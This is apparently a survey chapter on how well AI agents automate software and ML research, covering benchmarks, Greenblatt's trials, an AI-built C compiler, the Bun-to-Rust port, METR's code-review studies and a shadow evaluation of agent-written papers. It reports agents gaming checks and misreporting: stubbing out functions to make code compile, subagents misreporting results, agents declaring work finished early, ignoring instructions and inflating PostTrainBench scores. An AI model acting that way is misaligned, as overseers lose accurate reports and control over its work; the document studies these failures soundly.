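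Scores on this benchmark have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%, and according to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), several later systems raised results by adding structure to the agent's work. DataMaster arranges different attempts at data preparation in a tree and records what each attempt showed. AutoTrainess gives the agent set procedures for planning, training and evaluation. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes those procedures as incorporating human training expertise, so AutoTrainess's results depended partly on human knowledge.

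### Long searches on a noisy score

Earlier researchers found that agents' results on unseen data in machine-learning competitions peaked early and then got worse, although more time should help an agent that can test ideas quickly. They blamed overfitting, in which a solution comes to fit the particular data used to score it. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation on 30 competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model. Their system keeps a pool of solutions and has eight agents at a time modify or combine the better ones.

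They first let the agents split the data and report their own scores, as earlier systems had done, and saw the same decline. Then they fixed one split for the whole search, hid the answers from the agents and took the scoring out of the agents' control. They also set aside some data and used it only to choose the final solution.

With fixed scoring, the system beat an average of 71.8% of human entrants after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72 hours. With self-reported scores, it was at 56.8% after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72, so two more days of computing achieved nothing. (A later version with a stronger model reached 83.1% after 72 hours under fixed scoring.)

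Choosing the final solution with the scoring data instead of the untouched data made hardly any difference to the results. If the agents had been overfitting to the scoring data, the results should have been clearly worse. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise had caused most of the decline. A lucky split of the data or a bug would inflate a solution's score, and the search would then build on that solution even though it was no better than the others. In one case, a bug produced perfect scores whatever the data, so no later solution could score higher.

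This is encouraging for automated research, because a fixed and hidden scoring procedure is fairly easy to set up when the metric takes little compute. However, the hidden data here came from the same pool as the data the agents trained on, and the procedure wouldn't show whether a change still works on a much larger model.

### MLS-Bench and the search for new methods

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed *MLS-Bench* to separate invention from tuning. In each of its 140 tasks, the agent's job is to improve one part of a machine-learning system, such as the optimizer or the loss function (the quantity that training minimises), and it may edit only that part. The agent sees the full code of at least three strong human-designed methods. Its own method has to work in at least three settings, which may differ in data, environment or model size.

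On each measure, the weakest human method scores 0 and the best scores 50 out of 100. A task's score is the geometric mean across its settings, so excelling in one setting can't make up for failing in another. The best human methods average 42.6 rather than 50, mainly because different methods are best in different settings. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five agents, scored 28.1 on its first test and 36.0 after up to three tests.

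An agent could have matched the human score by resubmitting the best human method, but it was told to propose a new one. The shortfall therefore measures how much worse the agents' new methods were than methods they could already see. It varied by field. Opus 4.6 beat the human average in robotics, and in optimisation and theory it scored 50.1 against 41.3. It trailed most in research on making models trustworthy, where it scored 27.6 against 45.6.

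When Lyu and colleagues asked for engineering improvements instead of new methods, the weaker agents did better, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same as before. The evidence that agents are better at tuning than at inventing therefore comes mostly from the weaker models. But experts who read the submissions found that the agents generally recombined parts of the human methods and presented the result as new. Truly new components were rare, and the agents seldom explained why those components should help.

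Lyu and colleagues also cap the size of models submitted to the benchmark, because a larger model can score higher without a better method. When they removed the cap in one experiment, some agents enlarged their models, and a few of these submissions beat the best human method.

More computing didn't solve the problem. On easier tasks, sampling many proposals or allowing more rounds of experiments raised the best score for a while and then stopped helping. On a harder deep-learning task, the agent never matched the best human method, however much it searched. Lyu and colleagues also gave an evolutionary search only two of a task's three settings. Its scores on those two held steady or improved, but its score on the hidden one fell. Hambardzumyan's team had no such trouble with hidden data, probably because it resembled the visible data. In MLS-Bench, the hidden setting can be a different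 kind of problem.

One of Lyu and colleagues' experiments closely resembles the imaginary team's situation. In five tasks on training language models, agents normally get three full runs of a 345-million-parameter model. In the experiment, they could use the compute from the first two runs as they liked, training models with as few as 51 million parameters, choosing how much text to use, and running up to 20 tests before the final full run. A good researcher should do at least as well with this freedom as without it, since she could still choose two full-size runs.

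Four of the five agents did worse. Opus 4.6 used its budget aggressively and still did worse, while GPT-5.4, the only one to improve, used little of its budget. Five tasks are a small sample, and these models are older than Fable 5 and Opus 5. Those two tested carefully on the speedrun, which suggests that they might use the freedom better. The results are still fairly direct evidence that agents that can propose and code experiments may choose the wrong ones when they can run only a few.

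Even here, the agents had to make only some of a researcher's choices. Lyu and colleagues had already picked the question, collected the methods to beat and decided what would count as success. An agent would earn no points on any of these benchmarks for correctly concluding that the metric was poor or that the question wasn't worth the compute.

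## Large software projects checked by tests

With a good set of tests, an agent working on software can check its work thousands of times for almost nothing. In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research got very different results when he tried agents on two projects of this kind than when he tried them on a research task where progress was much harder to find.

### Greenblatt's trials

Greenblatt wrote a scaffold that mostly splits a job into pieces and hands them to different agents. He gave it two software projects that he thought would each take 3 to 30 person-years. He estimated that the agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, they had beaten or nearly beaten a large closed-source program in some respects, although their version had bugs and lacked some features. In the other, they seemed likely to produce something impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source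 equivalent. If his ranges are right, the agents did between 1% and a third of the work.

Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to pursue and which metrics to use, and he could reuse much of it. The agents still needed supervision. They often worked on the wrong thing, and they tended to say they were finished before trying the harder improvements. He had to remind them which metric mattered and tell them to keep going. He also had to tell them to clean up their code, though he had already asked for this in his instructions.

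The research task was to improve something in AI R&D that people had already optimised well. The agents made about as much progress as a strong human professional would in a few days to a bit over a week. They weren't good at finding ideas, choosing which ones to investigate or deciding how much effort each deserved. They spent most of their time trying to make gains with small tweaks, and a lot of it waiting for runs to finish.

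Measured in human working time, the agents achieved perhaps 10 to 80 times as much on the software projects as on the research task. These estimates are Greenblatt's alone, and nobody else can check them because he hasn't disclosed the tasks. He also doesn't report whether the agents had similar budgets for both.

### Why the research task went so much worse

A half-finished program might fail 400 of its 2,000 tests. Each failing test gives an agent a good idea of what to fix. If the agent picks an unimportant test, it loses very little, because the program has to pass that test eventually. If the agent stops too early, the remaining failures show that the work isn't done.

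In a well-optimised research project everything already works, so the agent has no list of failures to work through. It has to guess where the remaining gains are, and most guesses are wrong. When an idea fails, the agent learns only that it failed, and even that is uncertain if the measurement is noisy.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of an expert's ideas works, but only one in fifty of an agent's. If tests take so little time and compute that the agent can try 500 ideas overnight, it will find about ten improvements, and its poor taste will hardly matter. If it can run only 20 tests, it will find 0.4 improvements on average, while an expert running the same number will find two.

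Greenblatt relied on cheap work in this way when he tried to automate some small AI safety projects. The agents completed fairly straightforward pieces that would have taken a person between a day and a few weeks. Their biggest weakness was judgement, since they made poor choices or rated a result as good when it wasn't. He often compensated by having them do the project much more thoroughly than a person would, which involved a lot of low-value work. The imaginary training team couldn't do this with runs that cost $100,000 each.

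### What the trials imply for time horizons

Greenblatt estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on easily checked software than on METR's suite. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), by a METR employee, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours on that suite. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite has few tasks that long. Applying Greenblatt's ratios to the 12 hours gives the following:

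| Type of work | Horizon relative to METR's suite | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Random internal tasks at AI companies | A half to a third | 4 to 6 hours |
| METR's suite | 1 | 12 hours |
| Easily checked software, as he had expected | 4 times | 48 hours, just over a working week |
| Easily checked software, as he now estimates | 20 times | 240 hours, or six working weeks |

So the same model would have a horizon 40 to 60 times longer on easily checked software than on a typical task inside an AI company. Greenblatt thinks the factor of 20 could well be over 100. He directly estimated the horizon for the models available on 1 March 2026 at between a month and several years, provided the agents had a budget of about what it would cost to have people do the work.

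All these figures are for a 50% success rate. According to Greenblatt, that rate mostly reflects agents doing well on some projects and badly on others, rather than random failures on the same project. Horizons at a 90% success rate are much shorter. He predicted that at the end of 2026, 50% horizons on easily checked software would be years to decades, but 90% horizons would be perhaps hours or days.

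He expects the 50% figure to rise so quickly because an agent that reliably notices and fixes its mistakes can keep working indefinitely, so past some point each doubling of the horizon should be easier than the last. With good tests, an agent reaches that point sooner because its mistakes are easier to notice. He doubts that a better scaffold alone would produce similar gains on METR's suite, since he thinks most of the difference comes from the tasks.

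### A C compiler in two weeks

Other people have described similar projects in enough detail to show where the agents needed help. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes having 16 agents running Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents worked for two weeks without internet access and cost just under $20,000. Their 100,000-line compiler can build a working Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) for three families of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

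Carlini wrote none of this code, but he put most of his effort into the tests and other feedback the agents received. He collected test suites, wrote scripts that used the compiler to build well-known programs, and added tests whenever he saw the agents make a new kind of mistake. He says the tests had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude would solve the wrong problem.

The compiler also has limits. It can't produce compact enough code for an early stage of booting Linux on x86 processors, so GCC, an established compiler, compiles the code for that stage instead. The programs it builds run less efficiently than GCC's do, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Towards the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked before. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations but didn't fully succeed.

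Chris Lattner, who has led several major compiler projects, reviewed the code. According to Willison's summary of the review in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Lattner was generally impressed but saw AI coding as automating implementation and so making design more important. People have been writing C compilers for about fifty years, so the project probably needed few new ideas.

### Porting Bun to Rust

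The translation of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust was an even larger project but needed fewer design decisions. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, and Anthropic has owned it since December 2025. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate its 535,496 lines of code to Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the work took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

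He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. That could be optimistic, because people usually keep adding features to the old program during a rewrite, and the new version then needs them too. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years as a result. An 11-day rewrite largely avoids this problem.

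Sumner chose a mechanical translation that kept the program's existing structure. He first spent about three hours with Claude working out how patterns in Zig should look in Rust, then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. Two reviewing agents checked each change. They were told to assume it was wrong, and they couldn't see the reasoning of the agent that made it.

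None of the translated code worked at first, but the Rust compiler produced about 16,000 error messages, which gave the agents a list of things to fix. Once the code compiled, the failing tests gave them another list. In two days of automated testing, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

Sumner spent much of the 11 days watching the agents and changing their instructions. For example, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced some troublesome functions with empty placeholders. He then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the agents stopped using such workarounds within hours.

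Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version without changes. They make more than a million checks on each major operating system, and all of them passed before Sumner accepted the new code. Even so, at least 19 things that had worked in the old version were broken in the new one. One placeholder left over from the port cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that limit.

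The team has fixed all 19, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Sumner works for Anthropic, so he has an interest in the project's success, but some outside evidence suggests that the port works. Willison (2026) searched an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, so Anthropic is evidently using the new Bun in its own product.

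### Rebuilding programs without their source code

When Greenblatt wrote about his trials, METR and Epoch AI hadn't yet published their results on large software tasks. Rein (2026) announced the first of these results in April, in *MirrorCode*. MirrorCode is a benchmark in which agents try to rebuild 25 existing programs, including data tools, cryptography software and programming language interpreters.

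The agent can read a program's documentation and run the program on any input, but it can't see the source code or use the internet. It therefore has to design the new program itself, which the agents working on Bun didn't have to do. The agent solves a task only if its program's output exactly matches the original's on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests, so an agent can't pass by storing a table of the right answers.

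*SpecBench* (2026), a coding benchmark from the company Weco AI, has visible tests that check features one at a time, such as three commands in a database. Its hidden tests use those features in combination to catch subtler problems.

The most striking MirrorCode result is for gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The attempt technically failed because the benchmark requires passing every test, and the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001, missing one unusual case in a rarely used command. The result still seems like evidence of what the model can do, but the human time is an estimate rather than a measurement.

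Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score at launch (56%), though The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* notes that every model failed on the most complex tasks. Progress has been quick. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes the benchmark's creators as saying that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs.

The original programs are open source, so the models had probably seen many of them in training. Epoch AI checked for signs that the models had memorised the code. Agents rebuilt several programs without such signs and failed on some with them. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain most of the results, but it may have helped.

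### Are these really long tasks?

A project that would take one person a year might consist of hundreds of short jobs. A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that this explains much of the agents' success, and proposed a different definition of the time horizon. Under this definition, a project's time horizon is the smallest T for which an unlimited supply of people could finish it if each person worked on it for T hours and then left for good.

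For rebuilding a program, T may be small. A newcomer can pick a failing test, use the original program to see what should happen, write a fix and check that nothing else broke. The commenter thought that people with a few days each could complete such a project, so its real horizon might be a few days or a week instead of months. They would also write messy code and make many mistakes in the parts the tests didn't cover, which is roughly what agents do. On this view, we shouldn't expect agents to do nearly as well on long tasks that are hard to split up.

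An episode in the compiler project supports this. While the agents were working through test suites, each could take a different failing test. But building the Linux kernel was one big job, and all the agents got stuck. Each would find the same bug, fix it and overwrite the others' work, so having 16 agents didn't help.

Carlini solved the problem by having GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, while the agents' compiler handled the rest. If the kernel failed to run, the fault had to be in the files the agents' compiler had handled. This let the agents look for different bugs in different files. But a person had to think of the method. It also only worked because a correct compiler already existed, and a researcher asking a new question has nothing equivalent to check results against.

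Greenblatt agreed with much of the argument, including that the horizon would probably be only a few days under the new definition. But he pointed out that his estimates were for agents that cost between 1% and 100% as much as people would, not for agents with unlimited resources.

He also thinks a short horizon would matter more under this definition than under the usual one. If agents could match a team whose members each leave after a week, using at most about 100 times the normal amount of labour, he thinks they could speed up AI R&D a lot. They might also become better than people at this style of work, since they can quickly absorb what earlier agents have written down. He is unsure how much they could achieve on the most important tasks if those had to be split up this heavily.

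The METR employee writing in Planned Obsolescence writes that most software projects that take many months seem to be collections of tasks that take a few weeks, just as a hundred-question arithmetic test is a hundred short tasks. If so, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any size, with some agents managing the others. The employee doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

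The essay's example of a task that may really take a year is a mathematician struggling with a hard conjecture before making a breakthrough. Improving a well-tuned training recipe is probably somewhere in between. A team can run many experiments at once, but the results affect which experiments it should run next, and somebody has to understand how they fit together. A new agent could read notes on past experiments, but the notes may leave out why a result seemed suspicious or which failed idea deserved another try.

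### Code that passes tests but isn't ready to use

Tests also measure only part of the quality of the work they check. METR has studied this twice, using much smaller tasks than the projects above. METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) used 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours per task, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried the same tasks, and METR scored its code with tests from the original human solutions, which it hadn't shown the agent.

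The agent passed all the tests 38% (±19 percentage points) of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand and found none that a maintainer could accept without further work. Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the figures below are rough.

| Problem | Failed the tests (11 attempts) | Passed the tests (4 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
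| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Except in the first row, passing the tests made little difference to how often each problem occurred. METR estimated that the four passing attempts would need 26 minutes of repairs on average, about a third of the time a person took to do a whole task. An agent could still save time at that rate, though someone would also have to read its code.

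METR cautions that both projects have unusually strict standards and that the agent's scaffold was basic. It also calls the repair times very rough, because its own staff estimated them by comparing the agent's code with the human version.

For a larger study in March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers who make these decisions in practice. They came from three of the projects behind SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 real software problems. They reviewed 296 solutions from five AI models and 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, without being told who or what had written them. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human solutions, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68 to allow for their inconsistency. A model with an approval rate of 34% would score 50%.

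Even after this adjustment, the models' approval rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some had poor style, but others broke other code or didn't properly fix the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizon, but less sure of the exact figures, because the benchmark covers only a narrow range of task lengths.

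Approval rates also seemed to rise 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference is no longer statistically significant if one counts only models that were the best available at release.

METR also does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas people usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. The newest model in the study is from 2025, so more recent agents may do better, especially with reviewing agents like those Sumner used.

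Some of the maintainers' standards may matter less if agents end up doing most of the maintenance. METR's earlier study considers this somewhat unlikely, because clear, well-documented code becomes more useful as a project grows. The compiler may be an example of what happens without such code. The agents' code passed nearly all its tests, but the agents found it increasingly hard to add anything without breaking something else, a problem that tests of a program's current behavior can't measure.

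## Agents given the research questions of unpublished papers

METR's maintainers found faults in agents' code that the tests had missed. A research paper has no tests, so someone has to read and judge it. In the summer of 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their work. The agents handled nearly all the engineering, but the authors firmly rejected both of the agents' papers.

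### Why ask the original authors?

Automatic scoring leaves out much of what makes research open-ended. The main alternative has been to submit AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers don't know who wrote them. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known system for writing such papers, The AI Scientist, which goes from an idea to a finished paper. Its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a large AI conference. One scored high enough to be accepted, and the developers then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Another system, Zochi, got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, though people helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

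An acceptance is weaker evidence than it sounds. The NeurIPS experiments found that about half of the variation in review scores was subjective, in addition to the inconsistent decisions described earlier. NeurIPS doesn't expect reviewers to verify every line of a paper, and submissions have grown so fast that many papers go to reviewers who don't know the subject well. A reviewer with a few hours may not notice that a result is wrong or already known.

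Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that The AI Scientist produced papers for about $15 each and that a system called FARS wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. If a weak paper had a one in ten chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 of them would have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance, and the papers would cost $300. Trehan and Chopra (2026) did report their failures in *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet*. Three of their four attempts broke down during implementation or evaluation. The fourth was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental venue that required an AI system as first author.

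A paper's original authors are much better placed to judge the agent's work, because they have spent months on the question and can tell whether a result is new and whether the experiments support it. The agent can't look up their answer, because it isn't online or in the training data. Many forecasters expect AI to speed up research in a similar way, with researchers handing over whole projects and judging whether the results are useful. But each review takes an expert days, so the study covers only two papers.

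### Two questions and six days

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether researchers can break down a persona, a stable pattern of behaviour in a language model, into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. For example, a developer might train a copy of a model on formal text and subtract the original weights from the new ones. The difference is a direction, and moving the weights further along it should make the model more formal. The agent had to find a method of this kind, show whether the traits could be adjusted independently and combined, and test whether they affected some behaviour it hadn't trained for. The main existing alternative, activation steering, leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal signals as it runs.

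The other paper concerned TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. A user supplies some rows with known answers and some without, and the model fills in the missing answers with no further training. Its accuracy drops if the new rows come from a different population, such as a hospital with older patients, and nothing warns the user. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy had fallen, but not when the data had changed without reducing accuracy. The alarm couldn't use the correct answers for the new rows and had to make use of something specific to this type of model.

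Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. It had a Linux machine, access to the open web, $3,000 of API credit for its own model use and further credit for renting graphics chips (GPUs). It could hand work to subagents. The deadline was five days, later extended to six. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set budgets they thought were sufficient.

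The agents could ask a subagent to review their drafts any number of times. The subagent saw only the finished PDF and the NeurIPS review form. The agents could also use three outside AI reviewing tools. The best of these, refine.ink, charged for its reviews, and each agent had one credit, worth $60.

Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times. They fixed a bug that kept crashing the scaffold. They extended the deadline by a day because the agents had handed in papers that did not meet their own reviewer's standard and had listed what they would do with more time. They also asked for a more readable rewrite because the original text was nearly incomprehensible.

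### The authors' verdict

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (Reject) | 1/6 (Strong Reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none gave an advantage, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed this paper, called the argument a "proof by example". He accepted the observations because these signals don't work in his own experience either, but a handful of failures can't rule out every possible signal.

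The paper also proposed a simpler alarm that needs only the model's predictions. It beat two established methods on artificially altered data. On data that had changed naturally, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the agent didn't compare it with the two methods on that data. Nguyen thought the alarm was either identical to one earlier method or a fraction of another.

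The agents did much better at the engineering. They wrote long literature reviews, ran hundreds of experiments, used hundreds of GPU hours and produced complete documents. When four rented machines kept crashing during the TabPFN run, the agent traced the problem to a missing system directory and fixed it. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

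The Personas agent also made a discovery that interested David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed its paper. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. When the agent trained a model on only the style of such answers, the bad behaviour didn't spread.

The team read the logs and code and found no hidden experiments or misrepresented data in the agents' papers. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent had instructions to check their work and caught every case. Some agents on PostTrainBench behaved far worse, but they had an automatic score they could inflate.

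### One run from start to finish

The Personas agent planned to show that traits trained into a model carry over to behaviour outside the training, and to compare three methods during about 42 hours of exploration. After five hours it had some basic positive results from one method. It dropped the other two and stopped exploring.

An early test of whether traits carried over then found no effect, and the agent gave up on its main claim. But the test was weak, because the agent had picked five traits itself (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and trained on small sets of text that it had written by hand or generated with a model. Africa pointed out that the harmful behaviours the agent was looking for are hard to produce even in good conditions, and he thought the poor data largely caused the failure. A researcher might have built a better dataset and tried again.

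The agent instead used its compute to confirm the negative result. It repeated the experiment on models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, and on a model from a different family. Its AI reviewer gave the first draft 3 out of 10 and asked for stronger experiments, which the agent ran. In one of them, the agent gave a rival steering method the same training budget as its own method, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. In the final comparison, changing the weights worked no better than changing the internal signals.

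The agent then reported that it had finished, although its own reviewer still didn't recommend acceptance. When it got the extra day, it spent nine hours testing a new method on three GPUs. The method clearly failed, so the agent wrote up that result too and stopped. It had used just over a third of its API credit.

The remaining claims were modest. The weight changes for a given trait were similar across training runs and different from those for other traits. The agent's results for five traits didn't hold when it expanded the set to ten. It mostly measured a trait by counting how many of the model's words appeared on a list of words typical of that trait. Because it had trained the model on text full of such words, it was almost certain to find more of them. Africa called the writing "dense and heavily hedged", and even the agent's own reviewer complained about a 40-line block of caveats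 addressed to hypothetical critics.

Most of these steps look reasonable on their own, since researchers should drop claims that fail, repeat their experiments and compare their methods fairly with rival ones. But the agent based its next five days of work on one poor, low-effort test, and it checked the test's result far more carefully than the test itself.

### Five failure modes

According to AI as Normal Technology, the team spent over a hundred hours on the logs and identified five failure modes that recurred across the runs.

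The agents had poor judgement about how much evidence a good paper needs. The TabPFN agent artificially altered real tables to imitate a change in population. It used data with natural changes only in its last set of experiments, to support what it had already concluded. The agents' own reviews were also too generous, usually giving "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts thought were clearly unacceptable. Harsher reviews might have led the agents to change their plans more.

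The agents also responded to setbacks without much creativity. Their early ideas were good, but when those failed, they mostly added qualifications or switched to something less ambitious, when they needed to reframe the question, redesign a weak experiment or find a stronger test of the same hypothesis. Africa observed that the Personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Some of the study's coauthors blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into their early conclusions.

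The agents also had trouble backtracking. The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left before the original deadline but never went back to exploring. It could have given the question to a subagent that didn't know about the failed attempts, but the agents rarely used subagents this way. The task may be part of the reason, because the agent had to hand in a paper and couldn't simply report that it had found no answer.

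The agents managed their resources badly, even though they often checked what they had left. Both used less than half of their API credit. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents learn from human writing how long tasks take people, and so don't account for their ability to revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

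Finally, the agents increasingly ignored their instructions. Only one of the two used its $60 review. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review. The team tried to force longer exploration by barring the agents from writing for the first 48 hours, but a subagent could lift this restriction by declaring the exploration sufficient. Instructions can get lost on long projects because the scaffold condenses older material when the model's working memory fills up. Trehan and Chopra also list loss of memory and context among the recurring failures in their own attempts.

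These problems probably share causes. An agent that can't tell a weak test from a strong one has no reason to reconsider an idea that failed a weak test, or to spend money on a better test. The team saw the same weakness when it asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after two pilot runs. Fable 5 gave far too much weight to a single run and made sweeping changes to the rules, none of which seemed to fix the underlying problems.

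### Good criticism that changed little

The agents' reviewers found many of the faults the experts later found. In the Personas paper, both Africa and the agent's final self-review criticized the hand-picked traits, the circular measure and the unclear writing. In the TabPFN paper, the self-review made nearly the same point as Nguyen, that the failure of six hand-designed statistics "does not establish no advantage". In fifteen rounds of revision, no self-review recommended acceptance.

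The agents took this as a reason to tone down their claims. This was partly because the reviews listed fatal and trivial faults together, and the agents treated them as about equally important. Treating faults equally works for a list of failing software tests, but a paper based on the wrong data is still worthless after its author fixes twenty smaller faults.

The agents also handled conflicting reviews badly. One of the outside tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, while the other tools and the self-reviews were much less favourable. Both agents gave the lenient review too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

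Kirgis and colleagues see a gap here between AI's ability to produce research and its ability to judge it. If AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts to train better research agents, and open-ended work would gain something like the automatic score it now lacks. But rejecting two bad papers doesn't show that they can, because a program that rejected every paper would also have been right both times. A proper test would include strong papers, such as the ones the human authors wrote, to see whether the AI reviewers preferred them. The Stanford tool's verdicts show that AI reviewers don't always reject papers, but it recommended the wrong ones.

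A later study, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), suggests that AI reviewers agree more about a paper's faults than about how serious they are. Two AI models each reviewed five agent-written papers twice. Both gave high marks for correctness and lower ones for novelty, generality and clarity. But Gemini 4 Argon rated all five papers good enough for a workshop, while Muse Wonder expressed doubts about most of them and gave two outright rejections. For one paper, Gemini recommended minor revision and Muse recommended rejection. Neither model judged any of the papers clearly good enough for a conference's main programme, so this study doesn't show how well they recognise excellent work either.

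### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

A different model and scaffold might have avoided these failures, so the team repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex scaffold, keeping the time and API budgets the same. If the agent stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed its paper and the scaffold sent the agent back to work.

GPT-5.6, by contrast, spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying one hypothesis after another before it began to scale up a candidate. It then had a few hundred dollars left for writing, enough for only a couple of drafts. The paper had badly formatted figures and no appendices.

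The agent found and used a dataset that had changed naturally, which the Opus agent had mostly failed to do. It also registered its hypotheses in advance and honestly reported a negative result. Its AI reviewers rejected its drafts. Kirgis and colleagues say that its experiments were again too small and that its paper contributed nothing new. That assessment seems to be their own, because the published expert reviews cover only the two Opus papers.

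### What the collaborators had predicted

Before sharing any results, the team asked twelve collaborators what they expected. The median estimate was a 30% chance that the original authors would give a paper at least a weak accept, although one collaborator put it at 95%. Seven thought a failure would most likely come from a lack of creativity or judgement, and only one chose poor execution. Their more specific predictions were less accurate.

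| Prediction | Expected by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 | Yes |
| A loop of errors that the agent couldn't escape | 9 of 11 | No |
| Obvious formatting mistakes | 7 of 11 | Yes |
| Selective reporting of results | 7 of 11 | The team found none |
| Misreported experiments | 4 of 11 | By subagents only, and the main agent caught them |

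So they were too pessimistic about engineering and honesty. They also gave a median 60% chance of a more modest success, in which the agent gives a novel, defensible answer to the question or impresses the reviewer, but doesn't produce an acceptable paper. Whether the agents managed this is debatable, because the reviewers liked some of the minor findings but the agents didn't really answer either question.

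### How far to trust the result

Two papers are a very small sample. Both questions required original work at the standard of a leading conference, and agents might do better on research that extends existing results in small steps. The experiment also doesn't test whether companies need this kind of originality to make faster progress.

The study also didn't test a skilled researcher with the same six days and $3,000. The original authors had months and used far more GPU time, and many good researchers might also fail to produce a publishable paper under the agents' limits. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left much of their budget unspent, that they had to answer only one question from each paper, and that the reviewers complained about poor choices rather than too few experiments. This reply is fairly persuasive about why the agents failed, but without a human comparison we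 still don't know how far they fell short of a person.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Africa complained that the agent had missed the point of his paper, in a comment he said he wouldn't include in a real review. The reviewers also coauthored the study, and Stephan Rabanser, a member of its core team, coauthored the original TabPFN paper. A better design would have mixed the agents' papers with human ones on the same questions and hidden who wrote which. Still, anyone can see that a paper is too long, or that six failed signals don't prove a general impossibility, and the agents' own reviewers noticed many of the same faults. Bias could have lowered the scores somewhat, but it probably doesn't explain the rejections.

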